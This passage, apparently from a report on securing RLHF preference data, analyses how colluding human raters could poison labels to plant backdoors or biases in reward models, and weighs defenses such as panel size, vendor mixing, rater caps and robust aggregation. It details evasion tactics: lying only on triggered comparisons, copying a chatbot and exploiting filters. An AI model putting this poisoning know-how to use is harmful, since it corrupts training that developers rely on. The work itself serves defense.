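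The check depends on enough people answering X's requests, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who already controls a large share of all accounts. X also uses it only to prevent notes from being wrongly published, so a note that colluders have voted down stays hidden even if the requested ratings are favorable.

A chatbot developer could adapt the idea by asking randomly chosen users to rate randomly chosen answers, and comparing their ratings with those that users volunteer. If volunteers are much more enthusiastic than the random sample about one company's products, someone may be organizing them. The sampled answers would have to come from other people's conversations, because the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* depends on the same user writing the prompt and rating the answer. The developer would therefore need permission to show users' conversations to strangers, or would have to write the test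 prompts itself.

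## Can the way ratings are combined withstand raters who collude?

When several raters judge the same comparison, the developer has to combine their ratings into one label, and the rule for combining them determines how many colluders it takes to control the result. Community Notes has an unusual rule that requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Rating projects mostly use simpler rules, and researchers have designed others to work even when much of the rater pool is hostile.

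### Majority vote

Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that majority voting implicitly treats all raters as equally reliable and their errors as independent. On a panel of five, three colluders decide every comparison. Two are often enough, because they need only one honest rater to make a mistake. If honest raters are each right 70% of the time, two colluders who back the wrong answer win 66% of the time. On a clearer comparison, where honest raters are each right 95% of the time, the two colluders win only 14% of the time. A colluding minority therefore has the most influence on close calls, where a false label is also hardest to recognize.

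### Keeping the ratings that agree most

Some projects remove outlying ratings before combining the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five raters independently judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the comparison if even those differed by more than two points. Otherwise it rounded their average to the nearest whole number. Comparisons that rounded to 0 stayed in the published dataset, but the team did not train reward models on them.

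The table applies this rule to some invented panels.

| Honest ratings | Colluders' ratings | Average of all ratings | Average of the closest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, +1 | −3 | +0.8 | +2 |
| +2, +2, +1 | −2, −2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| +3, +1, −1 | −2, −2 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| +3, +1, −1 | none | +1 | dropped |

In the first two rows, the honest raters agree, and the filter removes the colluders' votes. In the third row, the honest raters disagree, and the filter helps the colluders. The plain average of −0.2 would have rounded to 0 and kept the comparison out of training. The filter instead discards +3 and +1 as outliers and produces a label of −2, although two of the three honest raters preferred the second answer. Without the colluders, the rule would have dropped the comparison because the honest ratings differ by four points.

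Two colluders who give the same rating agree perfectly, so to beat the filter they need one honest rater whose rating is closer to theirs than the three honest ratings are to one another. The filter treats a rating far from the others as a probable mistake, which is reasonable only if the ratings that agree were independent.

The rule also gave each rater a veto, because the team removed a comparison if even one rater marked both answers as invalid. A colluder could use this to delete comparisons that an employer dislikes, though a rater who did so often would be easy to find in the records.

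The agreement statistics would not reveal a successful attack, because two identical false ratings would raise agreement. After filtering, the raters' agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the team attributes partly to the filtering.

The filter also cannot remove a habit that everyone on a panel shares. Scale AI supplied the raters for the general, science and programming comparisons, and another company, Translated, supplied those for languages other than English. Scale's raters mostly gave ratings near −2 and +2, while the combined ratings from Translated's raters peaked near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to make stronger judgments, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Each panel came from one vendor, so comparing ratings within a panel could not show which explanation is right.

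### Gold questions

Gold questions test each rater against a known answer, so they don't depend on raters being independent. They are very good at catching careless raters. Suppose a developer asks 20 easy gold questions, which careful raters get right 95% of the time, and dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 17 right. This rule keeps 98% of careful raters but only about one in 800 of those who click at random.

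Gold questions work less well against raters who are trying to pass them. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, note that gold questions make little sense for open-ended tasks, where different answers can be equally good, and that they may fail when participants collude. For example, raters who compare notes may recognize a gold question because the developer gives it to everyone.

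Colluders who can't recognize gold questions may still pass if they rarely lie. Suppose they falsify 0.5% of comparisons, and the developer uses 200 gold questions that resemble the rest of the work. On average, each colluder will falsify one of the 200 answers. If honest raters get 30% of the gold questions wrong, each will make about 60 mistakes, give or take six or seven, so one more won't stand out.

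### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A developer without an answer key can estimate each rater's accuracy from the ratings alone. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, from the late 1970s. A common way to fit it starts with the majority labels, measures how often each rater agrees with them, and recalculates the labels with more weight on the raters who agreed most. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. The full model lets each rater's error rate depend on which answer is correct, so it can also detect someone who tends to pick whichever answer comes first.

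Dawid and Skene's method for combining ratings assumes that raters' errors are independent once the correct answer is known, and colluders can exploit this assumption. Suppose three honest raters are each right 70% of the time, and two colluders submit one shared set of answers that is also right 70% of the time. Any two honest raters agree on 58% of comparisons, while the colluders agree on all of them. In a large dataset, the method's best-fitting estimate is that the colluders are almost never wrong and the honest raters are right only about 58% of the time. The combined label is then always the colluders' answer, which is right 70% of the time. A simple majority vote of the five raters would be right 78% of the time.

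Copying on this scale is easy to detect, but more patient colluders could gain influence by working carefully, or by copying a good chatbot on every comparison they don't care about. With two possible answers, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is log[p/(1 − p)], which is 0.85 for a rater who is right 70% of the time and 2.2 for one who is right 90% of the time. Two colluders with the higher weight can outvote five honest raters with the lower one, since 2 × 2.2 is more than 5 × 0.85.

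### Algorithms for hostile pools

Other methods come with proofs that they tolerate a certain number of colluders. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, use a simple version of the Dawid-Skene model in which each honest rater has a single accuracy p. With two possible answers, a rater's skill is s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two honest raters i and j agree on a fraction a of comparisons, then

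2a − 1 = s_i · s_j.

Two raters who are each right 70% of the time have skills of 0.4, so they agree on (1 + 0.16)/2, or 58%, of comparisons. Given the other raters' skills, the rate at which each of them agrees with a rater provides a separate estimate of that rater's skill. The algorithm discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for every rater until the averages stop changing.

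Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm recovers the honest raters' skills if no rater shares tasks with more than F colluders and the network of shared tasks is "(2F + 1)-robust". This means that for any two non-overlapping groups of raters, at least one group has a member who shares tasks with at least 2F + 1 people outside that group. If the network isn't this well connected, some arrangement of colluders can defeat the algorithm. In a pool of 100 raters where every pair shares tasks, the condition allows 24 colluders. Ma and Olshevsky say an earlier method tolerates nearly half, but it needs most raters to have done most of the tasks, which is rarely affordable. In tests with corrupted workers added to real datasets, their algorithm did better than 12 others.

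*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) allows for many more colluders. It uses the full Dawid-Skene model, which describes each honest rater with K² numbers, where K is the number of possible labels. These numbers determine how often honest raters agree with one another. Colluders' agreement with one another need not fit the same pattern, so the algorithm divides the raters into two groups according to how well their agreement fits it. The result doesn't show which group is honest, so the developer has to identify one trustworthy rater or assume that most raters are honest.

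The method needs more than K² honest raters. For preference labels K is 2, so a pool of 100 with five honest raters could in principle include 95 colluders, if the developer can identify one of the honest five. Without a trusted rater, the colluders must be a minority. The algorithm combines the suspected group's labels into a single vote instead of discarding them, which limits the harm if the suspects are honest friends. It also assumes that colluders don't see the honest raters' answers, so the guarantee could fail if the raters share a chat room.

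The result by Steinhardt and colleagues also covers pools in which most raters are hostile. Raters score individual items, and the goal is to select the best ones. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the rest can collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are good, so they form a cluster that contains at least a fraction α of the pool. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. If α is 20%, there are at most five, and the developer can find a good one by rating some randomly chosen items itself and comparing its ratings with each cluster's.

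When reliable raters are in the minority, the developer needs to supply some ratings of its own. Without them, colluders could copy the honest cluster's pattern of ratings exactly but shuffle which items the ratings apply to, and the developer couldn't tell from the data which cluster was honest. The number of ratings the developer needs to supply doesn't grow with the size of the pool.

The number of ratings required from each rater is harder to accept. In the proof, it is proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of raters who are reliable, β is the share of items to select, and ε is the acceptable loss in the selected items' average quality. Reducing α from one-half to one-quarter multiplies each rater's work by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues think their method could probably work with fewer ratings.

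These guarantees hold however much the colluders coordinate, but they require the honest raters' errors to be independent of one another. If the honest raters share a preference for confident answers, or copy the same chatbot, none of the proofs applies.

### Lying only where it matters

The guarantees also do little to stop a colluder who is honest on nearly everything. Coordinating on 0.5% of comparisons, as in the earlier example of nine raters, barely changes the overall statistics. For two raters with 70% accuracy, it raises the agreement rate only from 58.0% to 58.2%.

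An algorithm that relies on agreement rates would therefore group these two with the honest raters and estimate their accuracy almost correctly. But those estimates describe how the two usually behave, and they behave differently on the targeted comparisons.

Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee is also about an average, so if the acceptable loss ε is 10%, colluding raters could corrupt 0.5% of the selected items and stay well within it. Lowering ε to 0.5% would multiply the ratings required from each rater by 160,000 and from the developer by about 400, at which point the developer might as well do all the rating.

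Once colluders have earned a normal reputation, the outcome of a targeted comparison again depends on how many of them are on the panel and how the honest members vote. Better estimates of rater accuracy can still help remove careless raters and crude spammers, which makes the remaining honest votes harder to overturn.

### When checking again makes things worse

Developers often ask for another opinion when they doubt a label. This helps only if the new opinion depends on whether the label is right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of a rater who prefers the longer of two answers, although the shorter is better. If later checkers also favor long answers, each approval seems to confirm the mistake.

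Suppose that checkers without this bias approve a correct label 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. A strong enough bias could raise approval of a wrong label to 70%. A system that treats the checks as independent multiplies the odds that the label is right by 7/3 for each approval and by 3/7 for each rejection. If it starts at even odds and receives seven approvals and three rejections, it will give the wrong label a 97% chance of being right. More checks with the same approval rate will push that probability toward 100%.

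JABER, the team's alternative, tracks two possible explanations for the approvals. Either the label is right, or it is wrong and the checkers are biased. In the example, if the developer initially put the chance of bias at 30%, the probability JABER assigns to the label being right would settle at around 70%, however many checks it ran. Reducing the remaining uncertainty requires a different kind of evidence. JABER can have someone label the comparison from scratch, which may be less subject to the bias than approving an existing label, or refer the case to an arbitrator.

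Yang, Liwang and colleagues found modest gains in simulations. JABER reduced total loss, which combines the cost of checks, wrong labels and unresolved cases, by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracks correctness and bias separately, and by 10.05% compared with one that plans only one step ahead. In one simulation with heavy penalties for mistakes, it accepted wrong labels in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a system that assumed independence. When the penalties were lower, it sometimes accepted more wrong labels than that system, because avoiding them would have increased the total loss.

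JABER was also tested on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with language models as the judges. It made no labeling errors and cost 2.67% less than the version with separate probabilities and 16.99% less than the version that plans one step ahead. In the simulations, JABER was given the strength of each bias and the kinds of check it affected. A developer may be able to estimate these for length bias, but not for a secret agreement among raters.

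Peer prediction is a family of methods that scores raters by how well their answers predict other raters' answers. These methods need no answer key, but raters who all copy one chatbot predict one another perfectly and would get the best scores. A developer who suspects a particular chatbot can run the comparisons through it and look separately at those where it chose the first answer and those where it chose the second. Within each set, pure copiers all give the same answer, so their agreement contains no information beyond the chatbot's choice. Independent raters still tend to agree with each other within each set because they can sometimes tell when the chatbot is wrong.

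This signal is weak and fades as chatbots improve. If the raters and the chatbot are each right 70% of the time, two independent raters' answers have a correlation of 0.14 within each set. If the chatbot's accuracy rises to 95%, the correlation falls to 0.03, and careful raters become hard to distinguish from copiers. The test also doesn't catch colluders who coordinate through some other source, since they would still agree after the developer had controlled for the chatbot's answers.

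### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can also distort a model without getting any facts wrong. Raters who disagree about what makes a good answer can each exaggerate their preferences to try to pull the model toward their own taste. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting a preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from raters with different preferences aren't strategyproof.

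One of their examples uses only two raters and two answers. Suppose the first rater values only brevity, the second values only warmth, and the method picks the answer with the highest combined value. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are truthful, A totals 1 and B totals ¾, so the method picks A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, their reported value for A drops to 0. The totals are then ½ for A and ¾ for B, so the method picks B. The first rater's real benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to 0.

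In the worst case, one such rater can make the result almost worthless to the group, no matter how many honest raters there are. This can happen when the rater strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method of combining ratings can do k times worse than the best policy, measured by the average benefit to raters. With 40 raters, that could mean only 2.5% of the achievable benefit.

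The proof treats RLHF as an election. Each possible behavior of the model is a candidate, each rater is a voter, and the training method is the voting rule. If raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves only two kinds of voting rule. One is a dictatorship, which always follows the same voter. The other chooses only between two candidates fixed in advance.

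A dictatorship and a rule that considers only two fixed candidates can both produce terrible results. Suppose the dictator values A at 1 and B at just under 1, while each of the other 39 raters values A at 0 and B at 1. The dictatorship picks A, which has an average value of 1/40, although B's average is almost 1. With only two fixed candidates, both may be nearly worthless to everyone when a third would have been excellent.

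Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by making extra assumptions and accepting that raters have a small incentive to lie. Their method first estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer. It then takes the median of these estimates for each feature, instead of the mean, and picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians. Suppose five raters value brevity at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the last rater claims 100 instead, the mean rises from 0.3 to 20.2, but the median stays at 0.3.

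The most that a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels would halve that maximum. With enough raters and labels, the method also approaches the best policy. However, the proof assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that a model can adjust its average score on each feature without affecting the others. Real features are often linked. An answer, for example, usually can't become much more detailed without becoming longer.

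The guarantee covers only a rater who lies alone, but a median still limits what a colluding minority can do. If four of nine raters report an enormous value for some feature, the median rises only to the highest value among the five honest raters. A strategyproof method also can't distinguish sincere preferences from paid ones. It keeps a bribed rater from having more influence than a sincere rater with the same views, but someone who bribes 20% of the raters gets the influence of that 20%.

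### Is ordinary RLHF already close to strategyproof?

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more reassuring result for ordinary RLHF, which pools all labels without recording who gave them. It assumes, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, that preferences are weighted sums of known features, and also that the mix of prompts is the same in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that draws a random rater for each prompt and follows that rater's choice.

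If every rater always picks the answer they prefer, this lottery is strategyproof. A rater has influence only if their name is drawn, and in that case they want the lottery to use their true preference. But less consistent raters can gain influence by exaggerating. Someone with a slight preference for A might choose it 60% of the time, so they could gain influence by choosing it every time. The examples from PRISM, in which people gave very different scores to nearly identical answers, suggest that real raters are some way from perfectly consistent.

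This is consistent with the result that strategyproof methods can perform badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case welfare loss for a lottery of this kind has no upper limit. The loss can be large when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, because the lottery is based on people's choices and not on how strongly they feel. In four real datasets, including Community Alignment, the loss was limited, although some people were worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random.

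The lottery can have different odds for different prompts, because a rater's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels on that kind of prompt, not their share of the whole dataset. Colluders who supply 0.5% of all labels but every label on prompts with a secret trigger will win every draw on those prompts. They would dictate the outcome wherever the trigger appeared, even though the rule would still be strategyproof, since no rater could gain by lying.

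### Training on labels that may be false

Many projects buy only one label per comparison, so they have no votes to combine. They can instead change training to limit the damage from false labels. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested their defense for DPO, which removes the K comparisons whose reversal could affect training most or, in a softer version, gives them less weight. Neither version tries to identify which labels are false.

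In the main experiment, the team flipped 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the resulting model diverged from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest potential effect, removing comparisons reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. This test favored the defense because the attacker had concentrated on the comparisons the defense was designed to remove.

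The defense did much less against an attacker who chose flips to steer the model toward a particular target. Here the team added a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. With the penalty alone, the divergence was 0.1296. Also removing comparisons lowered it to 0.1176, a 9.3% reduction, and the softer version lowered it to 0.1232. The defense is based only on how strongly a flip pushes the model, not on the direction of the push, which matters to an attacker with a target.

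The developer must also guess the maximum number of false labels. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defense discards good data. In the main experiment, the defense removed 48,000 of the 160,000 comparisons. The proofs cover only models whose preferences are weighted sums of fixed features, and the team has run only preliminary tests on small networks of other kinds.

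Across three datasets, the versions of DPO with the penalty stayed closer to the clean model than standard DPO did when 20 to 30% of labels were false. With fewer false labels, the penalty could do more harm than the attack. The share of false labels from a few colluding raters would usually be in that lower range, since a backdoor can take hold when only 0.5 to 5% of the data is false.

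## How many independent raters are enough?

No published study appears to have measured how many raters per comparison are needed to stop colluders from deciding the labels, so the figures below are calculated from stated assumptions.

### Winning a majority by chance

Let c be the share of the work that colluders do. Assume that the developer draws every panel at random from a large pool and takes the majority vote, and that honest raters are always right. Colluders then decide a comparison only when they happen to make up most of its panel. For a panel of n raters, the captured share is

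captured share = Σ C(n, k) · c^k · (1 − c)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

This is the jury theorem's formula with the colluders' share in place of the raters' accuracy. With three raters and 10% colluders, it gives 2.8%, the same as for the organizer who does 10% of the work at each of three vendors.

| Raters per panel | 5% colluders | 10% colluders | 20% colluders | 30% colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
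| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.27% | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.42% | 5.0% |

The backdoor that Rando and Tramèr tested worked in the reward model at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and reached the tuned model at 5%. If 10% of raters collude, three raters keep the captured share below 5%, and seven keep it below 0.5%. If 20% collude, meeting those limits takes seven and 15 raters. If 30% collude, it takes 17 and 39, which few projects could afford.

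Colluders usually can't tell which panels they control, so most of their false votes lose. If 10% of raters collude, a colluder has the one ally needed for a majority on only 19% of three-person panels, and the three allies needed on only 1.6% of seven-person panels. Each lost vote leaves a record of the colluder disagreeing with the panel, and the correct label trains the reward model against the attack. Colluders could avoid both problems by comparing the tasks they have received and lying only where they have a majority, but this takes much more coordination than agreeing on a trigger word.

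### When honest raters make mistakes

If honest raters are sometimes wrong, it takes fewer colluders to make the majority wrong. Suppose 10% of raters collude and honest raters are right 70% of the time. On a comparison that the colluders target, a randomly drawn rater is right with probability 0.9 · 0.7, or 63%. The table shows how often the majority is wrong on such a comparison.

| Raters per panel | Honest raters right 95%, 10% colluders | Honest raters right 70%, no colluders | Honest raters right 70%, 10% colluders |
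|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 30% | 37% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 22% | 31% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 16% | 27% |
| 7 | 1.1% | 13% | 23% |
| 9 | 0.48% | 10% | 21% |
| 15 | 0.05% | 5% | 15% |

On clear comparisons, the first set of numbers barely changes. Keeping the error below 0.5% takes nine raters instead of seven. Clear comparisons are the relevant case for a backdoor that makes a model help with obviously harmful requests.

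On close calls, larger panels do little to reduce the colluders' effect. Colluders add 7 percentage points to the error rate of a single rater, 11 points for a five-person panel and 10 points for a 15-person panel. A larger panel corrects more honest mistakes, but it also amplifies a small bias in one direction, whether it comes from colluders or from raters' shared preference for longer answers. Someone who wants a model to slightly favor one company's product, in answers of similar quality, would mostly be trying to influence close calls like these.

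### One source behind a whole panel

The formula also assumes that one panel member's honesty says nothing about the next member's. If a single vendor supplies a whole panel, whoever controls the vendor controls every vote on it. Let s be the share of panels that come from a single source, and let the attacker control a share c of the sources and of the raters on mixed panels. Then

captured share = s · c + (1 − s) · (captured share of the mixed panels).

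If one panel in ten comes from a single source and 10% of sources are captured, the first term is 1%. The total is 1.25% with panels of seven and 1.003% with panels of 15, and no panel is large enough to bring it below 1%.

A project can have many raters and still rely on one vendor for each comparison. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions rated answers for HelpSteer3-Preference, the dataset by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, but each panel of raters came from a single vendor. For about 80% of the published comparisons that vendor was Scale AI, so having several raters did not protect those comparisons against Scale.

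Mixing sources within each panel can make it impossible, rather than just unlikely, for an attacker to win a comparison. With ten vendors of equal size, two of them captured, and panels of five, the attacker wins 5.8% of comparisons if raters are drawn at random regardless of vendor. If the developer allows only one rater per vendor on a panel, the attacker never has more than two votes and wins no comparisons, as long as the honest raters are right. With three captured vendors, the attacker wins 8.3% under this rule and 16.3% without it. MultiPref, the dataset used in *ResponseRank*, has a simple version of this design, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged every comparison. Someone who controlled all the crowdworkers could force a tie but not win a vote.

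### Who chooses the comparisons

Random assignment does more for these results than panel size. If raters can pick their own tasks, a group that does a share c of the work wastes no votes and can decide up to

c · 2n/(n + 1)

of the comparisons. At 10%, that is 10% with single labels, 15% with panels of three and 17.5% with panels of seven. Larger panels help the attacker here, because winning a seven-person panel takes only four of the seven votes that the developer pays for.

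Random assignment can't help if the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, as in the Anthropic data. To control 5% of comparisons, colluders have to do 22% of the work with one separate rater and about 27% with a separate panel of three. But they would still choose the topics of their own prompts and could fill the dataset with their trigger, even if they lost most of the votes on it.

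Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm for hostile pools assigns items at random, giving each rater each item with the same small probability. It then removes assignments from any rater with more than twice the intended number of items, and from any item with more than twice the intended number of raters. These caps keep any one rater or item from having too much influence on the result.

### Pool size and caps on each rater's share

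An attacker has to recruit individual people, so the next table shows the smallest number of colluders who could decide at least 0.5% of comparisons. The numbers are for a pool where everyone does the same amount of work and honest raters are always right.

| Raters per panel | Pool of 40 | Pool of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 34 |
| 7 | 7 | 49 |

A larger pool adds little protection if only one person judges each comparison, but a lot if a panel does. For example, a team with 40 accounts, the number one organizer claimed to have had on Outlier, makes up 10% of a pool of 400 and decides 2.8% of comparisons on panels of three. In a pool of 4,000, the same team decides 0.03%. Making the pool ten times larger cuts the captured share by a factor of nearly 100 because two colluders have to be on the same panel to decide a comparison.

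Dividing the work unevenly removes most of this benefit. If 20 of the 400 raters do 80% of the work, five of those 20 could decide about 1.3% of comparisons, even on panels of seven. If all 400 did equal amounts of work, it would take 49 of them to decide 0.5%.

A few raters normally supply a large share of the data when nobody limits how much each person contributes. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the most active 1% of Community Notes raters supply 23.1% of the ratings, and the most active 10% supply 61.5%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build open reward models, fewer than 20 people labeled all the human data over about nine months, so each person supplied more than 5% of it on average.

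Other datasets show that limiting how much each person rates is practical. Zhang and colleagues gathered the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment from 3,603 people, about 65 each on average, and nobody took part in more than 249 conversations. Corrupting 0.5% of the dataset would take 18 average raters, compared with one at Anthropic in 2022. The dialogue study *Context Does Matter* (2024) limited each worker to ten tasks per batch, for the unrelated reason that people's judgments change as they get used to a task.

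The main drawback of a cap is that it can replace good raters with worse ones. Bai and colleagues relied on a small group partly by choice. They reviewed the writing of their roughly 20 most prolific crowdworkers and kept working with the ones they liked. A cap would have sent much of the work to people nobody had vetted. But they also invited this group to a Slack channel, so without a cap, most of the data came from people who could easily talk to each other.

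A cap is also impossible to enforce if the pool is too small. Limiting each person to 5% of the labels requires at least 20 people. *Aya Dataset* (2024), a volunteer project that collected prompts and answers in many languages, had a median of 15 contributors per language. In 12 languages, at most five people supplied everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi, one person did. Preference data for such languages would probably have the same problem, so the developer might have to check much of it or use less.

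Like the limits on chatbot users' ratings, a cap applies to accounts, so it is only as good as the vendor's checks that each account belongs to a different person.

### Why research on honest mistakes gives other answers

Published recommendations range from one rating per item to a hundred. Most come from research on evaluation, where ratings are used to measure a model rather than train it. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgments. When the measure was the average distance from the human score, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to show a significant difference. Using more items with fewer raters each worked best when the measure was the number of items on which each model did better.

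*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on DICES, the safety dataset. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) concluded that when ranking systems, a fixed budget is best spent rating many documents once each. In image labeling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) found that the benefit of adding raters leveled off after about six to eight. Adding raters from groups with opposing conventions lowered agreement.

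These numbers differ because estimating how harmful people find one answer takes many opinions about that answer, while ranking two systems takes many answers. Preventing a group from winning a vote is a third task, so a project that meets an evaluation standard of 25 raters has far more than it needs if 10% of raters collude and too few if 30% do.

In the 2026 study, giving separate batches to separate groups of raters increased the variance of the data because each group had its own habits. A developer using several vendors can avoid much of this increase by mixing vendors within every panel instead of giving each vendor its own batch. Mixing them also protects better against capture.

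### Seven labels once, or one label seven times

If raters make only honest mistakes, a training budget is usually better spent on one label each for many comparisons than on several labels each for fewer. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) found that labeling 12,000 examples once beat labeling 4,000 examples three times on all four language tasks and with every model they tested. On offensive language detection, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with triple labels.

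*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proved a similar result for an algorithm that estimates each worker's accuracy by comparing their labels with a model trained on everyone's. With enough data, one label per example is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. Preference raters may well be less accurate than that, so the proof may not cover them, but in the paper's experiments one label per example was also best with much less accurate workers. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) found that the noisier the labels were, the more relabeling old examples helped compared with adding new ones.

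Reward models can also tolerate a lot of random error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped random labels in Anthropic's data and measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Halving that gap required swapping about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one, far more than a backdoor needs. A developer who collects only one label per comparison because reward models tolerate noise is therefore relying on evidence about random errors, not deliberate ones.

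The cost of collecting several labels per comparison depends on who does the rating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a labeled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, one label for each of Anthropic's 42,537 harmlessness comparisons would cost about $4,000 to $30,000, and seven would cost $30,000 to $208,000, which a large developer can afford. But if lawyers who earn $400 an hour take five minutes per comparison, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $330,000 with one label each and $2.3 million with seven.

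### Cheaper than seven labels

A developer can get most of the protection for less by stopping early when raters agree. Under one such rule, the developer asks randomly chosen raters one at a time until one answer leads by three votes. With 10% colluders and honest raters who are always right, the colluders win with probability

1 / [1 + (0.9/0.1)³] = 0.14%.

Against 10% colluders, collecting labels until one answer leads by three votes takes an average of 3.7 labels per comparison, and the captured share is half that of a fixed panel of seven. Against 20% colluders, requiring a four-vote lead takes an average of 6.6 labels, and the captured share is 0.39%, slightly better than with a fixed panel of 15. If honest raters are right 95% of the time, the three-vote rule still does as well against 10% colluders as a fixed panel of nine, with an average of 4.2 labels.

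In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) simulated a more elaborate version that learned how reliable each worker was and asked for more labels until it was confident enough. Their pool mixed ordinary workers, who were right about 60% of the time, with experts and adversaries. A majority vote of about 21 workers was right 71% of the time. The adaptive methods were more accurate, and at moderate confidence levels they also cost less. Two of them stayed accurate until about 35% of the pool was adversarial. But the adversaries lied on almost every question and acted independently, which made them easy to identify. Ma and Olshevsky found in experiments that adversaries do more damage the more closely they coordinate.

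Another option is to relabel only suspicious comparisons. In their best version, Chen and colleagues labeled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples that the model fit worst. In most of their tests, this matched or beat spending the whole budget on single labels.

A backdoor could escape this check, because a model trained on the poisoned labels may learn the trigger and fit those labels easily. Testing each rater's labels with a model trained only on other people's labels would be safer. In Rando and Tramèr's data, a clean 7B reward model would contradict about 73% of the 212 false labels, or 155, along with about 27% of the honest ones. Collecting two more labels for each contradicted comparison would increase the labeling bill by 54%, compared with 600% for panels of seven. Even if the new raters corrected every false label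 the model contradicted, 57 would remain, or 0.13% of the data.

Random checks are better at catching attackers than at repairing labels. A reviewer who reads a random 2% of the same dataset can expect to see about four of the 212 corrupted comparisons, and has only a 1.4% chance of seeing none. The reviewer might not recognize them as corrupted, but four prompts from one rater that contain the same strange word would be a good clue.

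Checks that only count disagreements need far more data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *How Humans Help LLMs* how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a careful rater from one who guesses on some comparisons. On three of four preference datasets it took 100 to 500 per rater, because so many comparisons were close calls. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to redo a large part of the work. The team instead proposes showing raters some comparisons twice to see whether they repeat their choices. This catches guessing with less work, but it would miss a colluder who always favors the same company, because that rater's choices would be consistent.

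### Where to spend first

If a handful of people supply most of the labels, limiting each person's share should come first. Otherwise, an attacker can recruit only the busiest raters. The limit requires no extra labels, though it may require more training and vetting.

Once the work is spread out, larger panels help most when the comparison is clear and colluders make up well under half the pool. Three randomly assigned raters are a reasonable minimum where a false label could do serious harm, with more added whenever the first three disagree. For close comparisons, removing the colluders' influence would take impractically large panels. A developer might do better to leave the closest comparisons out of training, or to record the split vote instead of a single winner.

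If the likely attacker is a vendor or someone who could pressure one, having raters from separate vendors matters more than the number of raters. With one rater from each of three vendors, the other two can outvote a rater from a captured vendor, but if all 15 raters come from that vendor, nobody can outvote them. The vendors need different owners and different people behind their accounts, and a developer may not find three such vendors for some specialties.

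## What can rater independence not prevent?

Honest, independent raters can still help someone capture a model if that person controls the instructions they follow, the labels they have submitted, or the answers they compare. Since all the raters are honest in these cases, outvoting dishonest ones doesn't help.

### Instructions that every rater follows

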